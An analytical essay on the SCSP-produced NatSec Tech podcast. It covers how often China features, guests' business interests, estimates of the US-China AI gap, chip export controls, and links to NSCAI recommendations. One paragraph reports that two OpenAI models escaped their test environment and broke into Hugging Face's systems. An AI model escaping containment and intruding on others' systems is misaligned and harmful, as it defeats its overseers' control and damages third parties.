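# The NatSec Tech podcast, hosted by Jeanne Meserve, on US-China competition in AI and technology

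## The podcast, its producer and what the episode list shows

*NatSec Tech* is an interview podcast about new technology and US national security. Jeanne Meserve, a former television correspondent, hosts it, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit policy organisation in Washington, produces it. SCSP's leaders argue that the United States is in a contest with China over technology, above all AI, and could lose. The podcast's episodes cover a much wider mix of subjects than that contest.

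Meserve reported for ABC News and then for CNN, where she worked as an anchor and later covered homeland security. SCSP describes her as a "veteran award-winning journalist". She asks the questions on the show, so guests' claims about China or AI are their own. SCSP publishes the written episode descriptions, and their wording is evidence of how it wants to present a conversation.

Episode 3 of *NatSec Tech* came out on 1 February 2023, according to the feed of its producer, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The show was fortnightly from the outset, so it began around the start of that year. In *NatSec Tech Episode One*, Meserve talked to Mac Thornberry, a member of SCSP's board of advisers, about how to connect large security interests to the American public. SCSP promised conversations on AI in schools, "synthetic labor" (AI systems doing the work of employees) and export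 controls, but did not list China as a topic.

The format has barely changed since. Meserve talks to one or two guests for about half an hour, sometimes on stage at one of SCSP's own conferences. SCSP added video to the audio show with episode 100, on 15 April 2026, though it had already tried video for a run of five interviews in late 2023. By 13 May 2026 the feed had reached episode 102. The size of its audience is hard to judge. Podnews' *NatSec Tech* page shows 44 ratings on Apple Podcasts and Spotify, averaging 5.0, but most listeners never rate anything, so the low count is only weak evidence that this is a small specialist show.

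### SCSP and the commission before it

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari ran its staff. It issued its final report in March 2021. When it closed that October, Schmidt set up SCSP with money from his family's philanthropy to continue the commission's work as a private organization. He became its chair and Bajraktari its president and chief executive. The name refers to the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger directed for the Rockefeller brothers in the 1950s. Bajraktari was a guest on the podcast in episodes 20 and 46, and Schmidt in episode 75.

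SCSP calls its subject "techno-economic competition", meaning rivalry between states over technology, industry, and the wealth and power they bring. The idea is that these reinforce each other, because a country that leads in an important technology earns more from it, can spend more on research and weapons, and makes other countries depend on its suppliers. On this view, a shortage of engineers or the lack of a magnet factory is a security problem, which explains why a national security podcast spends time on schools.

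Compute and export controls are two more terms that come up whenever the competition is about AI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving it to users takes more. Very few companies can design or manufacture the best chips, so a government with influence over those companies can try to limit who gets them. It does this through export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Here the goods are AI chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department introduced broad controls on these exports to China in October 2022, a few months before the podcast began.

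### How often China appears

The episode list offers a simple test of how far the show presents technology as a contest with China. Of the hundred episodes numbered 3 to 102, fourteen have "China", "Chinese" or "PRC" (People's Republic of China) in the title or description, and only two of those refer to competition with China in AI.

| Year | Episodes | China in title or description | AI competition with China |
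|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3–36 (34 episodes) | 2: episodes 16, 17 | 0 |
| 2024 | 37–65 (29 episodes) | 3: episodes 43, 59, 65 | 1: episode 65 |
| 2025 | 66–92 (27 episodes) | 8: episodes 68, 74, 77, 79, 81, 83, 85, 90 | 1: episode 83 |
| 2026, to 13 May | 93–102 (10 episodes) | 1: episode 94 | 0 |

One of the two AI episodes is an interview with Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, about open-source software and what SCSP's description calls "the global AI race". The other is with Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where the AI competition is one of several topics listed, along with space technology and faster delivery of equipment to soldiers. SCSP therefore presented only one episode as mainly about the US-China AI contest. A looser search for "AI" alongside "China" would also return episodes 77, 79 and 81, but only because SCSP's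 annual conference is called the AI+ Expo and one guest's former job title included "Artificial Intelligence".

The other twelve episodes are about the wider rivalry. Rob Atkinson compared the two countries' approaches to the technology competition in July 2023, and two weeks later Kendra Schaefer explained the Chinese view of it. Channing Lee discussed six everyday technologies. Later episodes covered more concrete subjects: the Indo-Pacific, Chinese hacking groups, biotechnology, rare-earth magnets, shipbuilding, the ownership of Chinese companies, American investment in Chinese technology and the Pentagon's purchasing rules. These subjects are close to what SCSP means by techno-economic competition and fairly far from a race between two national teams to build the best AI model.

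More than half of the China episodes came out in 2025. Part of the rise could be due to longer descriptions, which have more room to mention China. SCSP wrote a single sentence for most early episodes and a full paragraph for many later ones. But the 2026 descriptions are the longest of all, and only one in ten mentions China, though ten episodes are too few to show a decline. More likely, Meserve and SCSP follow the news. The interview on rare-earth magnets, for example, came out in May 2025, the month after China restricted their export.

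### What the count misses

The count probably understates how much China comes up, because it is based only on titles and a few lines of text about half-hour conversations. Five of the hundred episodes (25, 27, 64, 66 and 72) have no description. One of these, "Establishing U.S. Global Leadership in the Era of GenAI", very likely discussed China.

SCSP's episode descriptions do not always name China, even when the subject involves it. In Episode 7, from March 2023, Meserve interviewed Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary of Commerce whose bureau administered the new chip controls aimed at China. The description refers only to technology as a "cornerstone of national security" and to the role that export controls could play. Two episodes later her guest was Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry that ends with the US-China struggle. SCSP described his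 subject as "a critical technology in the global competition", leaving readers to understand that the competitor was China.

At least five other descriptions also suggest a rival without naming it. They concern "global" competition in technology or science (episodes 26 and 75), rivalry with "adversaries" (episode 40), an international space competition (episode 56) and adversaries' manoeuvring satellites (episode 92). Adding those five, Miller's episode and the five blanks to the original fourteen brings the total to 25, or 26 with Estevez. This count is generous, because some of the eleven or twelve added conversations may have been about Russia or no particular rival. Even so, roughly three quarters of the list shows no sign of China.

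Ukraine comes up repeatedly in the remaining episodes, usually for what the war has taught about drones and adaptation. Four episodes deal with fusion energy. In others, Meserve discusses cyber diplomacy with an Estonian ambassador, deepfakes and business fraud, AI in emergency management, and Utah's attempt to regulate mental health chatbots. Several are about risk or rules: the ethics of AI in warfare (episode 12), AI governance (15 and 24), the European Union's AI Act (35), and how AI and gene editing make sophisticated threats easier to create (91).

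No title or description mentions humans losing control of advanced AI, the main worry of many AI safety researchers. The closest is the description of episode 97, on the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, in which SCSP describes a shift away from "Western-centric safety concerns" towards mass adoption in the Global South. As noted, the descriptions are thin, but brevity alone is unlikely to explain the omission across a hundred episodes.

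If the show presents AI as a US-China race, it does so in the conversations rather than in SCSP's labels for them. The episode list is better evidence of who gets to speak than of how the show frames AI.

### Who the guests work for

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) identifies its own chair, staff or advisers as guests in thirteen of the hundred episodes, almost as many as feature China. Several of the thirteen were made to present an SCSP publication. In October and early November 2023, the show released a series of episodes, most under ten minutes long, in which staff summarised chapters of the report *Generative AI: The Future of Innovation Power*. In early 2025, three consecutive episodes promoted *Fusion Power: Enabling 21st Century American Dominance*, a report from SCSP's commission on fusion energy. Meserve's independence as an interviewer matters less in such episodes,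 since host and guest are both there on behalf of SCSP.

Many of the other guests come from technology and defence companies. Keith Strier of the chip designer AMD was the guest for episode 100, and Josh Parker of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, discussed energy use. Other guests have included Felipe Millon of OpenAI, Greg Little of Palantir, which sells data software to the Pentagon, and Rozanski of Booz Allen Hamilton, who has appeared twice. Executives from Airbus's US defence business, the satellite company Planet Labs and the drone maker PDW have also appeared, as have guests from government, universities and the press. For many early guests, SCSP's description gives a name but no employer, so listeners must look up what interest a speaker may have in the subject.

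The pattern is sharpest in the China episodes. In at least five of the fourteen, a guest's company stands to gain if Washington worries more about China:

- Vulcan Elements makes rare-earth magnets in competition with Chinese producers (episode 77).
- Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton sell to the US military (episodes 79 and 83).
- Datenna tracks Chinese technology and its military links (episode 81).
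- WireScreen maps Chinese business networks so that customers can spot ties to sanctioned firms (episode 85).

This makes agreement among such guests weak evidence, because most of them were likely to agree anyway. They may still be right. China does dominate rare-earth magnets, and people who track Chinese companies for a living know things that others don't.

SCSP also has a direct partnership with NVIDIA, a joint task force on AI and the future of work. When Meserve interviewed the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in March 2026, SCSP introduced him as a member of the newly formed task force. The task force's subject isn't China, but NVIDIA has a large financial stake in export controls, which restrict sales of its chips and which SCSP exists to influence. Unlike defence contractors, NVIDIA would benefit from looser controls because it wants to sell more to China, so SCSP's corporate ties don't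 all push it towards a harder line.

The best-known criticism concerns Schmidt's investments. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected with him had made more than fifty investments in AI companies while he chaired NSCAI, a commission whose recommendations helped direct public money towards the same industry. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest. CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied fully with the commission's requirements. Congress had wanted people from the industry on the commission, and several other members ran technology companies.

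That reply addresses the charge of misconduct but not the concern that his investments affect his judgement. A man with large holdings in AI can sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that his country must spend more on it, but outsiders cannot tell how much the holdings contribute to that belief. The podcast's claims about China's progress therefore need support from someone outside this circle before listeners give them much weight, particularly when they come from SCSP's own staff or from a company with something to sell.

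## What guests say about the AI lead, chips, talent and money

Most *NatSec Tech* guests who discuss China seem worried that America's lead is shrinking or that its dependence has gone too far. SCSP publishes short episode descriptions rather than transcripts, and some of these name a topic without giving the guest's position. Several guests have explained their views at length elsewhere, and those statements are the best guide to what they think, though they may have put things differently to Meserve.

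### How far ahead the United States is

SCSP released Kevin Xu's episode on 18 December 2024. Earlier that month he had told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that China was "like a year to maybe a year and a half behind" the best US models (*Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race*, Frazier, Xu and Patja, 2024). He called this a personal estimate and said the gap kept shifting.

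Xu's own best example suggested a smaller gap. He said the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had come close to matching o1 around Thanksgiving. OpenAI had previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, only that September, so China was roughly three months behind on the newest kind of model. Xu's longer estimate makes sense only if he meant AI capability as a whole.

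Both companies planned to release their answers to o1 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xu traced this practice to the early 2000s, when Chinese firms built on free software to catch up without paying American vendors. China's industry ministry later made open source a policy goal, hoping for two or three globally recognised projects by 2025. Xu speculated that giving technology away had also become a form of soft power.

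He therefore favored light regulation. A Chinese company needs some form of approval or registration before it can release even a routine chatbot update, and he thought ChatGPT could never have come out under such a system. He also wanted government weapons experts to test each new model before release. He called China's growing contribution to open source a net good, because "for the most part, code is just code".

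An incident in July 2026 gives his view some support. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate, Sebastian Mallaby wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*.

Xu's estimate of the lead is now far out of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which people can use only through their developers' own services. He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models on many kinds of task. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months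 behind, so China leads in open-weight models.

The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind. Most of the difference from Raschka's figure probably comes from the skill tested. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured general capability with an index that merges many benchmarks and found an average lag of four months since January, close to Raschka's three. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent Chinese models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the cyber gap has narrowed too.

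Cyber skills may lag behind general ones partly because developers can prepare for many general benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Another possible reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which may transfer good answers more easily than the long chains of trial and error needed to break into a network. If so, the three-month figure slightly understates how far behind the Chinese models are, and the cyber figure is the better guide to military or intelligence uses.

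Both figures compare models anyone can download with models anyone can buy access to, so they only approximate the US-China gap. American labs also have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese labs may have some too. Still, both figures are well below twelve months, the low end of Xu's range. The guests who assume an American lead are right, but the lead is too short to count on for long.

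Kyle Chan said in a July 2026 explainer for the Brookings Institution that Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of the capability of American ones at lower prices. It isn't clear what the 90 per cent measures, but many businesses would accept that trade-off, so a country could lead on benchmarks and still lose customers on price.

SCSP's episode 17, *Kendra Schaefer on China's Take on the Technology Competition*, has a one-sentence description that adds nothing to the title. Schaefer heads technology policy research at Trivium China, a consultancy, and has discussed the subject more recently on its podcast. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in summer 2026, she and her colleague Andrew Polk described the Chinese government as trying to balance competitive models, security and control. According to Trivium China, the commerce ministry had reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about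 export controls that could change how Chinese companies release model weights.

A government that might hold back its own companies' best models is weighing speed against other things, which complicates the idea of a race in which each side simply wants to go as fast as it can. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the *ChinaTalk* podcast, went further on Mallaby's show and said that the Chinese "still don't really believe" how strange and disruptive AI will be. If Beijing did restrict the release of weights, open-weight models would stop being a good measure of what China can do, and the measured gap could grow even as the real one shrank.

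Horacio Rozanski of Booz Allen Hamilton also touched on the AI competition in his episode, but SCSP did not indicate how large he thought the lead was or what he thought it depended on. The episode's title is about delivering technology rapidly to "warfighters", which suggests that he cared at least as much about how soon soldiers get AI as about who builds the best model.

### Chips and compute

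The guests' clearest argument for keeping the lead is about compute. Before appearing on episode 7, Commerce Department official Alan Estevez publicly explained the new chip controls at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The transcript, CNAS (2022), describes controls meant to limit China's ability to develop, buy, make and use advanced chips, chipmaking machines and supercomputers.

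Estevez still held this view in January 2026, after the Trump administration had relaxed the controls. According to the law firm Covington's (2026) summary of his remarks, he argued that selling advanced chips to China would narrow the gap because a shortage of compute is one of China's main constraints. He also said that security officials worry less about the chips themselves than about the AI capability they make possible.

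Xu agreed with part of this. He told Frazier and colleagues that the controls had been tough enough to keep China "reasonably behind", assuming the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, remains the route to much more capable AI. If some other design needs far less compute, the controls matter less. He also said Chinese factories had got round some of the controls by making fairly advanced chips on older machines, printing each layer in several passes. Many of these chips were faulty, so China perhaps could not make as many as it needed. The controls announced on the day of the interview therefore targeted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them working, and more of the equipment for making such parts.

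Xu endorsed the controls but had two doubts. He thought the US had not properly explained to its allies how the controls made Japan or Europe safer. Japanese and Dutch companies make essential chipmaking machines and earn a lot in China, and in December 2024 their governments did not seem ready to match each US restriction. Xu also saw an "overemphasis" on denying China technology and too little effort to rebuild American industry. Intel, the leading American company that both designs and manufactures processors, had just lost its chief executive, and Xu thought it was floundering.

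It is hard to test whether the controls work, because US policy keeps changing. Trivium China's *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, by Schaefer and Polk, had already highlighted Washington's conflicting messages about loosening or tightening the controls, and how Beijing perceived those messages. The rules also had a large gap, because a Chinese lab that could not import NVIDIA's best chips could rent time on them in a data centre abroad.

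A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The Business Times (November 2026) reported from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

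That would matter, though perhaps less than it sounds. A developer's lag grows by a month for every month it goes without releasing a better model. If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, its lag would rise by up to twelve months between releases instead of six, and its average lag would be about three months longer. This assumes that each new model catches up as far as the last one did, which may be optimistic for a company short of compute. But DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu could release something better in the meantime, if they have chips.

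Moonshot's forecast supports Estevez on the main point, since a company that could easily replace American chips would not expect such a delay. But the forecast comes from unnamed people describing the worst case for a company with good reason to dislike the rule. It is more certain that the earlier controls, which leaked, did not stop a Chinese company from getting within about three months of the best public models. Nobody can directly measure how much closer it would have come without them.

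Keith Strier of AMD discussed compute in episode 100. SCSP summarised his theme as a shift from AI as a novelty to AI as "a matter of sovereignty", roughly the idea that a country should not have to rely on others for its AI. At an industry conference, Strier called on governments to build AI infrastructure quickly, with open architectures and a wider range of chip suppliers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AI Sovereignty Is Key to National Security, Says AMD Global AI Leader*. In Washington AI Network's *Power, Prediction, and the AI Infrastructure Race* (2025), an interview at SCSP's expo, he had also described many countries competing to build giant data centres.

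This is still a race, but far more than two countries are in it, and some of them want to depend less on American companies as well as Chinese ones. Strier's advice also suits his employer, AMD. AMD is NVIDIA's main challenger in AI chips, so a government that wants more suppliers will probably buy from it. The advice may still be sound, since relying on a single supplier is a weakness.

### People, money and knowledge of Chinese companies

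Sree Ramaswamy's February 2026 episode was about a shortage of technical people in government. He is chief innovation officer at the NobleReach Foundation, which recruits engineering and computer science graduates into public service for short periods. SCSP described his aim as creating "dual citizens" who move easily between government and companies, so that the US keeps its technological edge. The description did not mention China, and the argument hardly depends on having a rival, because any government that buys and regulates AI should employ people who understand it. But an official who expects to return to industry in two years may go easy on a future employer.

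Andrew King runs Future Union, which urges American business to side with democracies. SCSP summarised his November 2025 argument as a warning that US firms and investors are funding, sometimes unknowingly, Chinese innovation that undercuts American security. In a *Fortune* article two years earlier, King (2023) wrote that the University of Michigan had put $1.6 billion into 83 China-related funds, the University of Texas the same amount into 29, and the University of California $1.5 billion into 22. He wanted such institutions to stop chasing these profits, and thought they had leverage because China was "in dire need of American capital".

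The sums are large, but they don't show how much money reached companies that matter to security. A China-related fund might own a chip designer or a chain of tea shops. The claim about leverage looks weak for AI. Xu described a rush of private and state-backed money into Chinese AI companies after ChatGPT, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Cutting off American investors might slow some Chinese start-ups and would keep universities from financing a foreign army's suppliers, but it is unlikely to decide who has the best model. King is also a venture investor in early-stage technology companies, a business that could gain if American institutions brought their money home.

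An investor who took King's advice would first have to find out who owns what. Two other guests, David Barboza of WireScreen (episode 85) and Jaap van Etten of Datenna, sell ways to do that. In SCSP's *Jaap van Etten on Rethinking Tech Policy in the U.S.-China Competition* (episode 81), van Etten discussed how to use public information to follow "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces.

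Their case is stronger than their commercial interest might suggest. Export controls, sanctions and investment rules often depend on knowing who a customer really is, and a banned company can set up a subsidiary under a new name. The new rule on remote access makes this harder, because a data centre operator in a third country may have to work out whether a customer is really a Chinese lab. Better records would help with these checks and would also help officials clear harmless companies, which is useful even to people who think Washington exaggerates the threat.

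### Magnets, biotechnology and Schmidt's second thoughts

China has the advantage in rare-earth magnets, as the US does in chips. In episode 77, Meserve talked to John Maslin of Vulcan Elements and Nadia Schadlow, a national security scholar at the Hoover Institution. SCSP described China as having a near-monopoly on processing rare earths and making the magnets, which go into consumer electronics, F-35 fighter jets and submarines. The resulting policy is to build factories in the US or in friendly countries, even at higher cost.

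The episode also complicates the case for chip controls. The US and China can each hurt the other by withholding supplies, so Washington has to expect retaliation when it tightens the rules on chips. China's restrictions on rare earths in April 2025 had just shown how quickly that can come. A race is a poor comparison because the two countries also supply each other.

Caitlin Frazer made a similar case about biotechnology in April 2025. She directs the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it on the field. She came on the podcast to discuss the commission's report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. SCSP said the conversation focused on "growing strategic competition with China".

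A week later, the show featured Eric Schmidt discussing how AI and biotechnology are coming together. In its summary, SCSP stressed that science is underfunded at a time of intense global competition. The implied remedy, more public money for research, is one of the easier recommendations in the series to accept, because new medicines are worth having even if China never becomes a threat. Schmidt's personal investments, which have already drawn criticism, are a reason to look closely at which research he wants funded.

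He has also said things that fit poorly with an all-out race. In December 2025 he told an audience at Harvard that AI would be able to learn on its own within four years, and warned that such learning needs limits. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) quotes him on "recursive self improvement", in which AI improves itself without human direction: "This is not true today." Accepting limits may slow a country down, and a lead of only a few months leaves little room for that. Schmidt could reconcile the two positions by arguing that a bigger lead would allow more time for caution, though this calls for faster American development now. He could also argue that China should accept the same limits, which would require an agreement with the country his organisation was set up to compete against.

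## How the episodes match the NSCAI and SCSP reports

Much of what Meserve's guests recommend on China was already in the NSCAI final report, which came out almost two years before the podcast began. But the chip controls that Alan Estevez defended went well beyond the commission's advice, and SCSP has added a good deal of its own on energy.

### What the commission recommended

The commission's main finding on China was conditional. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. The United States was still ahead on most of the leading indexes, but the gap was closing quickly, the commissioners wrote in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in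 some applications, and said that America "must win" the competition. (Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was the commission's vice chair.)

The commissioners framed the competition as a race, but with limits. They rejected a comparison with the race to the moon. They wanted regular high-level talks with China on AI and biotechnology, and "targeted disentanglement", or cutting ties in a few key sectors while continuing joint research and most trade. They also wanted Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

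Their most precise target was for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced microelectronics. A generation is a step in manufacturing that fits more transistors onto a chip. Each takes roughly two or three years, so two generations is a lead of perhaps four to six years. Most of the world's best chips came from a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China. Schmidt and Work thought it would take about $35 billion in federal money to revive American chipmaking.

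The other half of the chip plan was to slow China down. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for exports to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Officials would refuse an export licence unless the seller made a strong case for it.

The commissioners were much more cautious about the chips themselves. They warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly hurt American companies and might make the United States less competitive overall. Under their proposal, firms selling high-end AI chips to China would only have to certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales every quarter. The commissioners admitted that such rules would not stop a determined adversary from getting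 the technology.

NSCAI wanted the government to double its non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Part of that would go through a new National Technology Foundation, and *Accelerating AI Innovation* (NSCAI, 2021) proposed raising the foundation's budget to about $20 billion a year. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025. The $32 billion and $8 billion add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called a "modest down payment".

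The talent plan was bolder than anything in the podcast's episode descriptions. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021) has these main proposals:

- a green card (permanent residence) for every foreign student who earns a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university, has a job offer in the field and poses no security risk
- 280,000 employment-based green cards a year instead of 140,000
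- 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion
- a second National Defense Education Act, after the 1958 law that Congress passed in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik

One stated aim of the doctoral green cards was to "force China into a dilemma", presumably between losing its best graduates and stopping them from going abroad.

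To coordinate all this, the commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. The vice president would chair it, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day. The commissioners thought no existing body could settle disputes among security, economic and scientific officials.

### What SCSP added and changed

SCSP published *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* in September 2022, eleven months after the commission closed. Its main addition was a "techno-industrial strategy" of government support for advanced technologies that drive growth and matter for security. SCSP wanted microelectronics, 5G networks and AI to move faster from the laboratory to the market, with the government stepping in where the market falls short. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since Schmidt and Work had already dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial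 policy" in 2021.

SCSP became more flexible about the White House council. It wrote in *A Competitiveness Agenda* that the country still had no hub for technology strategy, but that several arrangements could work, including partnerships between government and business. Part of its *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) is about finding an "organizational home" for the job. Meanwhile SCSP, a private organisation, had spent a year trying out the process itself by bringing leading figures together to assess technologies. The commission had wanted the vice president to oversee this work.

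SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) is the more openly combative report. SCSP modelled it on NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that set out a long American struggle against the Soviet Union, and called success between 2025 and 2030 critical. SCSP also widened the list of opponents, describing China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the introduction as apparently united in intent, with the other three helping Russia sustain its war in Ukraine. This wider list fits the podcast better than a two-country race does, given how often Ukraine comes up.

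The deadline had also moved. In 2022 SCSP wanted to improve the American position by 2025. A later date is consistent with that goal, since a country can prepare by one year for a contest that peaks in another. But it makes the urgency hard to test, because there is no particular year by which SCSP could be shown to be wrong.

SCSP's work in 2025 and 2026 was narrower and more practical. Its fusion commission reported on an energy source that no company was yet selling. In 2021, NSCAI had included energy storage in its list of essential technologies, but not new ways to generate power. SCSP also published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and worked with NVIDIA to set up its task force on work.

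No episode description gives SCSP's position on selling advanced AI chips to China, an issue that has divided Washington since the Trump administration relaxed the controls. The NSCAI report is a poor guide to that position, because its plan would have allowed most such sales while requiring certificates and quarterly reports. Anyone at SCSP who wants a ban has to argue that the facts have changed since 2021. That argument is reasonable, because AI models have become far more capable and depend more heavily on compute.

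| Subject | NSCAI proposal (2021) | SCSP position | Matching episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lead | Win the AI competition; China could overtake within a decade | 2025 to 2030 is critical | 46 (SCSP's own work); 65 and 83 (outside guests) |
| Chips | Stay two generations ahead; deny China advanced lithography machines; only light rules for AI chips | Move microelectronics to market faster, with government help | 7 and 9 (outside guests) |
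| Talent | More green cards; scholarships; a new education act | Task force with NVIDIA on AI and work | 98 (task force member); 99 (outside guests) |
| Energy and compute | Energy storage; shared computing for researchers | Fusion power | 69 to 71 (SCSP's own work); 100 (outside guest) |
| Investment | $32 billion a year for AI research; disclosure by Chinese investors | Public support where markets fall short | 75 (SCSP's chair); 86 and 90 (outside guests) |
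| Allies | Joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands; a technology coalition of democracies | Work with allies against four aligned opponents | 33 and 82 (outside guests) |

Some of these matches are only approximate. For instance, the commission worried about Chinese money entering American technology companies, and Andrew King, in episode 90, about American money going to China. The talent episode with Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb was about retraining workers and making states "AI-ready" rather than competing for foreign scientists.

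### When SCSP presents its own work

In episode 46, Ylli Bajraktari discussed *Vision for Competitiveness*, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had just published under his leadership. In episode 30, Ylber Bajraktari of SCSP and Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, discussed a series of war games that SCSP and RAND had run together. In a war game, players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Such games can reveal gaps in a plan, but they are weak evidence of what a real opponent would do because the designers choose the rules. SCSP did not name the opponent in its description.

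In episodes 69 to 71, guests discussed the fusion commission's report. They included David Kirtley, who runs the fusion company Helion, and Bob Mumgaard, who runs its competitor Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Both companies would gain from public support for fusion. In episode 76, SCSP's Nandita Balakrishnan and the Turing Institute's Anna Knack discussed how AI might forecast geopolitical crises. This topic follows directly from the NSCAI's prediction that intelligence would benefit from AI more than any other national security work.

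SCSP produced the work discussed in these episodes and then used its podcast to publicise it. The episodes are good evidence of what SCSP wants listeners to know, but they don't show that anyone else agrees. The report and the episode are not independent sources, because both give SCSP's opinion.

### When an outside guest agrees

Agreement from an outsider ought to count for more, but its origin is hard to trace. SCSP chooses the guests and can pick people who already share its views. Guests and commissioners also read the same news and work in the same small policy community. In January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, CNAS (2021) had recommended a national technology strategy based on promoting American competitiveness, protecting American advantages and working with allies. The commission's programme has much the same outline. Neither need have copied the other,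 since both drew on ideas already common in Washington.

Raimondo is an example of the problem. As commerce secretary, she oversaw the chip subsidies and the October 2022 controls. She later co-chaired the Council on Foreign Relations task force that produced *U.S. Economic Security: Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies* (2025). If her views resemble SCSP's, she may have learned from its reports, its staff may have learned from her decisions, or both may have reached the same view from the same facts.

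*Vision for Competitiveness* similarly overlaps with *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a month later, in June 2024. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the two and says that *Situational Awareness* had probably been influential, but that mainstream Washington discussion was already moving in the same direction.

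Some of the outsiders are also closer to SCSP than they appear. SCSP introduced Nadia Schadlow, one of the guests on rare-earth magnets, by her posts at the Hoover Institution and the Hudson Institute, but in its 2022 report it had thanked her as a member of its board. Steve Bowsher, the guest in episode 86, runs In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. His predecessor, Chris Darby, was one of the fifteen NSCAI commissioners. These ties make the guests' agreement with the reports less independent.

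A bill that cites the commission, or an official who credits it, would be better evidence of influence. Without either, it would help to show that the government adopted an idea so specific that nobody else was likely to have thought of it.

### Which proposals became policy

The closest match is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories and a 25 per cent tax credit for building them, close to the $35 billion and the tax credit that the commission had recommended. But Congress had already authorised the grants in the annual defence act that became law in January 2021, before the commission's final report came out. The final report therefore cannot have started the policy, though the commission may have helped through the recommendations it had been publishing since well before the defence act. That act is named after Meserve's first guest,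 Mac Thornberry, who was then retiring from Congress, and this kind of influence may come more from people than from documents.

The US government's chip controls of October 2022 went further than the commission had recommended. Allen (2023), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described them as a reversal of nearly three decades of policy, partly because the rules no longer depended only on who the buyer was or what the buyer intended to do. The commission had recommended that narrower approach for AI chips. The controls on chipmaking equipment were closer to its advice, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules in 2023.

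The commission's most distinctive ideas did worse. SCSP was still looking for a substitute for the White House council in 2022. The House passed a bill that would have exempted people with advanced science and engineering degrees from the green card caps, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) urged Congress to keep the provision, but the final CHIPS and Science Act left it out. In 2024 the National Academies were still asking for a law modelled on the National Defense Education Act. This pattern suggests that the commission succeeded mainly with proposals that many others were also making.

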